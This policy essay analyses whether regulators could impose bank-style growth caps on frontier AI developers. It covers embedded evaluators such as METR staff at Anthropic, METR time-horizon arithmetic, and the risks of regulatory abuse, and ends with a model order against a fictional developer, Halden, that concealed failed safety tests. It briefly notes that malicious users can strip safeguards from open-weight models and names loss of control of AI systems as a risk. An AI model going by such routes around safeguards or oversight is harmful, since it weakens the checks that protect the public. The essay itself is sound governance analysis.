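American regulators could cap Wells Fargo and TD Bank because five things were already in place. Each bank needed a licence, answered to examiners who knew its internal operations, and reported an audited figure for its size. Regulators also had a working idea of what good controls in a bank look like, and they employed people who could judge whether a bank had corrected its faults. Little of this exists for AI developers in December 2026, though governments could create some of it within a few years.

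| Condition | AI developers in December 2026 | What could fill the gap | A cap without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | None in the United States or the EU | A power to block a model's release | The developer has less reason to accept it |
| Resident examiners | Six METR staff at Anthropic, by invitation | A legal right of entry, with reports to the regulator | The regulator relies on the developer's word |
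| Audited measure of size | Scattered records at chip makers and cloud providers | A chip registry and audited logs | Only limits that outsiders can see, such as public release, are enforceable |
| Standards of good control | Largely written by each developer | Common test methods and reporting rules | It suits clear breaches, such as false reports |
| Regulator able to judge remediation | New offices that have not yet had to do it | More staff, steady funding and authorised assessors | Nobody can say when it should end |

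In both banking and AI, the company itself is a suitable target for an order. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating AI companies instead of models, partly because developers change their models almost weekly. Ball doesn't propose growth caps, but a cap on a company would likewise still apply after the developer replaces its best model.

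### Leverage without a licence

A bank that wilfully breaches an order can lose its status as a bank, so it has a strong reason to sign one and obey it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes letting the government block or reverse a model's release, modelled on the FAA's control over aircraft. This would give an AI regulator some of the leverage that bank regulators have. The power would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner.

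This would in effect license each model rather than the company. It could still support a growth cap, because a developer that feared losing its newest model might accept a milder limit. Boeing did so when the FAA was considering suspending its production certificate. Without such a power, a regulator would need a settlement or a court order, and the developer could dispute the link between its breach and the cap until the fault no longer mattered.

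### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has compared its new arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

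For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That right is useful to readers, but a bank regulator has a stronger protection because a bank can't withhold examiners' findings from the agency that decides on penalties.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of independence matters less if evaluators only gather evidence that a regulator can check. Revocability is a more serious problem for a growth cap, because a developer could end the evaluators' access as soon as they found grounds for imposing the cap.

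In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Nobody has settled how to pay them, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and there are no standards for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

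Other developers have made looser promises. In September, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the agreement's terms as "police yourselves".

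These arrangements could train people who later work as examiners. But for them to support a cap, a law would have to let evaluators enter uninvited, stay when the company wants them gone, and report everything to the regulator. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision of this general kind may be the best way to manage the risks while leaving room for innovation. Without such supervision, a regulator that stops trusting a company's reports may have to halt the company's operations, as California's DMV did with Cruise.

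### Standards, and people who can apply them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for registration, reporting, and processes to set safety standards. Three years later, California requires reports of serious incidents, but each large developer still writes the safety framework it must follow. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that inconsistent test methods make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Evaluators who test only the model can also miss the effect of its harness, the software that turns it into an agent. Solaiman said a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one.

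Ball goes further and argues that some questions about controlling AI may never have good answers. If so, an order requiring a developer to make its models "safe" would have no clear end. But a regulator doesn't need to answer those questions to find out whether a developer ran the tests it reported and whether it left out the failures. False reporting is therefore one of the few faults for which a regulator could now set a workable condition for lifting a growth cap.

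Bank regulators sometimes judge badly too. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all collapsed in spring 2023, and they were three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets. The collapses led Tarullo (2026) to re-examine the whole system of supervision in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* An AI regulator could be useful while far from perfect, but it would start with less experience than the bank regulators who missed the dangers at these three banks.

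Money may be a bigger obstacle than talent. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff, but he warns that Congress has underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support its task. A regulator short of examiners could still announce a growth cap in a day, but it would then have trouble deciding whether to lift the cap, and the delay would mostly hurt the capped company.

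### What 88 months would mean at the pace of AI

The Wells Fargo cap lasted about 88 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, 88 months would contain

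88 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 24 doublings

or growth of more than 16 million times. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so 24 doublings would take them to tasks of about 450 million hours, or some 225,000 years of full-time work. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and a figure that large mainly shows how far it is from anything a regulator could plan for.

The arithmetic is more useful for shorter limits:

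| Length of limit | Precedent | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | DBS | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 9½ months | Kotak Mahindra | 2.6 | 6 times |
| 31 months | N26 | 8.6 | About 390 times |
| 88 months | Wells Fargo | 24.4 | About 23 million times |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error in the doubling time, the time horizon would grow between 2.9 and 3.6 times over a six-month limit, but anywhere from about 5 million to 150 million times over 88 months. The reanalysis could not test for a possible bias from METR giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

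Naam (2026) doubts that the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real-world horizons would lag the extrapolations by only about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which is a more serious problem for the trend. Even if the true doubling time were twice METR's, though, horizons would lengthen by nearly 80% during a six-month cap.

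A growth cap may be far more powerful against an AI developer than it was against a bank, because AI grows so quickly. Suppose a developer has 30% of a market that doubles every year. If it can't grow, its share falls to 15% after one year, 7.5% after two, and about 0.2% after 88 months. A regulator could therefore put strong pressure on a developer with a cap that lasted only a few months, or one that slowed growth without stopping it.

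The same figures also suggest that a slow regulator could ruin a company that has done what it was told. The Federal Reserve took about five months to reject Wells Fargo's revised plans. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 in five months, and competitors may have replaced their best models by then. Customers and investors might leave well before the regulator decided. An AI regulator would need to answer within weeks, and if it couldn't, another remedy would be better.

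The speed of AI development also changes how a developer can prove that a correction lasts. Wells Fargo could spend years showing that new controls worked on much the same accounts and loans. A developer's new testing process might work on one model and fail on another released months later. It would make more sense to measure the proving period in new models than in months.

### Users who go to a rival

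Many of the companies that Wells Fargo turned away took their deposits to regional banks. A person whom an AI developer turns away can open an account with a competitor in minutes. Let h be the share of the capped developer's users whom its fault harms each year, r the same share at the competitor, and s the share of refused users who go there. If the rest go without, the cap reduces harm among the people it keeps out only when

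h > s × r

If nine in ten switch, the cap helps as long as the competitor is at most about 11% more harmful. If the competitor is twice as harmful, the cap makes matters worse once more than half switch.

The danger seems greatest with foreign models whose weights anyone can download. Ball notes that malicious users can remove the safeguards from such a model, often with very little computing power. But they can do this whether or not a regulator caps a developer. A cap mostly diverts ordinary users, and what matters for them is whether the foreign model is less reliable or less private than the one they wanted.

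Fear of the same penalty may make a competitor more careful, as supporters of caps can argue, but only if the competitor answers to the same regulator and expects to be caught. The threat wouldn't deter a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no local business to lose. The banking evidence isn't encouraging even under ideal conditions, since TD Bank and Kotak Mahindra neglected known faults while regulators restricted their competitors.

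A cap that applies only to new users lets people who already depend on a service keep using it, but it protects a developer's market position less than it would a bank's. ChatGPT recently gained about 100 million weekly users a month, and a year at that pace would double its users. A business that can't add accounts for new staff may also move everyone to another supplier. To prevent this, an order could let existing business customers increase their number of accounts by a fixed percentage.

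Competitors also need spare chips to serve the users the capped developer turns away. When computing power is scarce, many of those users will have to wait or do without, which lowers s and strengthens the case for a cap. This effect disappears if the capped developer rents its unused chips to those competitors.

Slowing every developer at once would avoid the problem among those that took part. Constantin reports that Amodei has asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so competitors can coordinate on safety, and that more than a thousand people at AI companies asked for a pacing mechanism in July. But a government that adopted such a slowdown would still need a separate penalty for misconduct.

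### The danger of giving anyone this power

Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe bank supervision as central to a long conflict between clear rules and official discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that supervisors sometimes hold real power with limited accountability, but finds that they often use it effectively. A growth cap on an AI developer would test that optimism. The developer might sign almost any order to get a shorter cap, because each month under it would cost so much. Its consent would therefore be weak evidence that the order was fair.

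The usual protection against a wrongly imposed cap is a court, but an ordinary appeal could take a year, and a developer that won would not get back the growth it lost. The judge should therefore decide within a few weeks whether the cap stays in force during the appeal. Written triggers would make that possible because the judge could check whether the developer filed a false report and missed a deadline to correct its reporting, without first assessing the whole company.

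The law professor David Zaring told American Banker that growth limits would always be "a last resort" because of the harm to bystanders. A statute could put this into practice by requiring the regulator to explain why a fine would not be enough.

A government could also use the power to punish a critic or a company that refused a contract. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, during a dispute with the administration, shows why developers might fear this. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four listed risks and protected against political favouritism. Officials could also spare a friendly company, which courts would find harder to deal with because there would be no order to challenge. A rule could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it confirms a trigger but decides against a cap.

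People outside government might also misuse the power. Ball warns that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers, doctors and the media, and that developers would exploit their superior knowledge. Ball proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

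If such a body withdrew its certificate, the developer would presumably lose that protection, and its exposure to lawsuits would increase with its number of users. This would act like a fine on growth, without a regulator having to choose a ceiling. Developers could weaken the system by choosing who certifies them, although Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. The same private bodies could instead check the facts for a regulator while a court decided the penalty, which would divide power over developers without letting them opt out.

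A developer that supplies the armed forces could also get round a cap by seeking a national security exemption, and secrecy would make it hard to tell how much of its growth served that purpose. A narrower exemption would allow a fixed amount of computing power for specified work. The government could keep the work secret and still tell the judge and a legislative committee how large the exemption was.

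Dependence on a few suppliers might stop a regulator from acting at all. Ball describes the leading developers' services as a form of digital infrastructure. Suppose three developers of equal size serve a market that is about to double. If a regulator caps one at its current size, the other two must each grow by 150% rather than 100% to meet demand, and they may raise prices instead. A regulator that foresees this may tolerate misconduct it would punish in a smaller firm. A cap at least keeps the existing service running, so it should be easier to use against a large supplier than a ban.

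### A model order

Suppose a developer called Halden tells its regulator that a new model passed all 200 of its safety tests. An employee reveals that it failed 14 and that managers left those results out. The regulator fines Halden and gives it 60 days to correct its reporting. An outside assessor then checks the next model and finds that Halden has again left failures out of its report.

Halden starts with 100 units of computing power and would double them every six months. It uses 65 units for capability research, 24 for customers and 4 for safety research, and leaves the other 7 idle.

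| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A second false report after a deadline to correct the first |
| Quantity measured | All compute that Halden owns or rents, in a common unit, averaged over each month |
| Level | 100 units, the total on the day of the order |
| Units covered | Halden, its subsidiaries and other companies' chips when they run its models |
| Exemptions | Up to 10 extra units for safety research and misuse checks, and 5 for critical users such as hospitals |
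| Limits on activities | Outside tests before Halden sells a new model or uses it in research; no publication of weights |
| Release condition | 130 units after three months, 180 after six and no limit after nine, each after a clean check |
| Duty of the regulator | A decision within 30 days of each request, and a list of unmet conditions every three months |
| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the regulator renews the cap with reasons that a court can review |
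| Non-compliance | After nine months without progress, a cut of 10 units every quarter |

The order caps total compute because the regulator can check that figure against outside records. A cap on capability research alone would depend on Halden's own descriptions of its computing jobs, and Halden has twice filed false reports. The order also forbids Halden from reducing its safety research below the original four units.

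The exemptions bring back some of the labelling problem, so Halden must run exempt work in separate, metered data-centre space that the assessor can inspect. It must also give up its profit from exempt critical users, much as Wells Fargo gave up its fees on emergency loans, because that profit would give it a reason to label as many customers critical as it could.

At each step, the assessor chooses 50 reported tests at random, repeats them and compares the results with the original logs. Repeating them properly requires access to the model's weights and its harness. If Halden had misreported 5% of its tests, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one misreported test. If it had misreported only 2%, one sample would have a 64% chance, but three samples together would have a 95% chance. The first check covers existing models, and each later one covers a new model. Since a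 model can pass a test on one attempt and fail on the next, a different result should start an inquiry but not automatically count as a false report.

Halden's managers might respond by cutting off some free users and giving the chips that served them to researchers, hoping to have a much better model ready when the cap ends. Suppose they move eight units, which raises capability research from 65 to 73, and delay the reporting reforms so that the ceiling stays at 100. If efficiency triples each year, after six months their research does about 1.9 times as much work as it did at the start, compared with about 3.5 times without the order.

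The ceiling slows Halden's research without stopping the company from building a stronger model. But Halden can't sell that model or use it in its own research until outsiders have tested it, so the managers have an expensive product that earns nothing. Their best course is to fix the reporting they neglected. The order fails if they can secretly use the model inside the company, so the assessor needs the computing logs and employees need a safe way to report. Some of the free users will have gone to competitors, and whether that makes them safer depends on which competitors they choose.

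### Compared with a daily fine or a withdrawal

Suppose Halden takes in $1 billion a month when the order begins, and its revenue grows in line with its computing power. The model it misreported brings in 60% of its revenue. Without any penalty, Halden would take in about $15.8 billion over nine months.

| Remedy | Cost to Halden over nine months | Limit on growth | Present customers |
|---|---|---|---|
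| Model order, every step on time | $3.5bn of revenue | Ceiling rises in steps, then ends | Keep their models |
| Model order, no progress | $6.8bn of revenue | Ceiling stays at 100 units | Keep their models, unless Halden moves chips away from them |
| Fine of $250,000 a day | $68m | None | Unaffected |
| Withdrawal for 19 days | $0.4bn of revenue | None after the model returns | Lose one model briefly |
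| Withdrawal for nine months | $9.5bn of revenue | Loss of customers | Lose one model, and many would leave |

The fine in the table is the Schatz-Warner bill's maximum for one violation, and it is far too small to influence a company this size. If 30% of Halden's lost revenue would have been profit, a fine of about $3.9 million a day would cost Halden as much as the order does when Halden meets every step. The equivalent fine could be higher, because Halden may have to pay for chips it has ordered and can't use.

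A fine that large, combined with compulsory outside tests, would be a serious alternative. It would turn no customers away, and the money would go to the public. But Halden could still expand its research at full speed, reaching 283 units of computing power after nine months instead of 180. The regulator would have to decide whether faster research by a company with unreliable safety reports was dangerous enough to justify the extra cost of a cap.

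Neither a cap nor a fine protects people from the model Halden has already released. If the 14 missing failures included, say, detailed help with a cyberattack, the regulator should withdraw that model until the assessor has repeated the tests, which might take a few weeks. If the tests then showed the model was safe enough to return, the cap could begin the day it returned and stay in place while Halden fixed the process that had hidden the failures.
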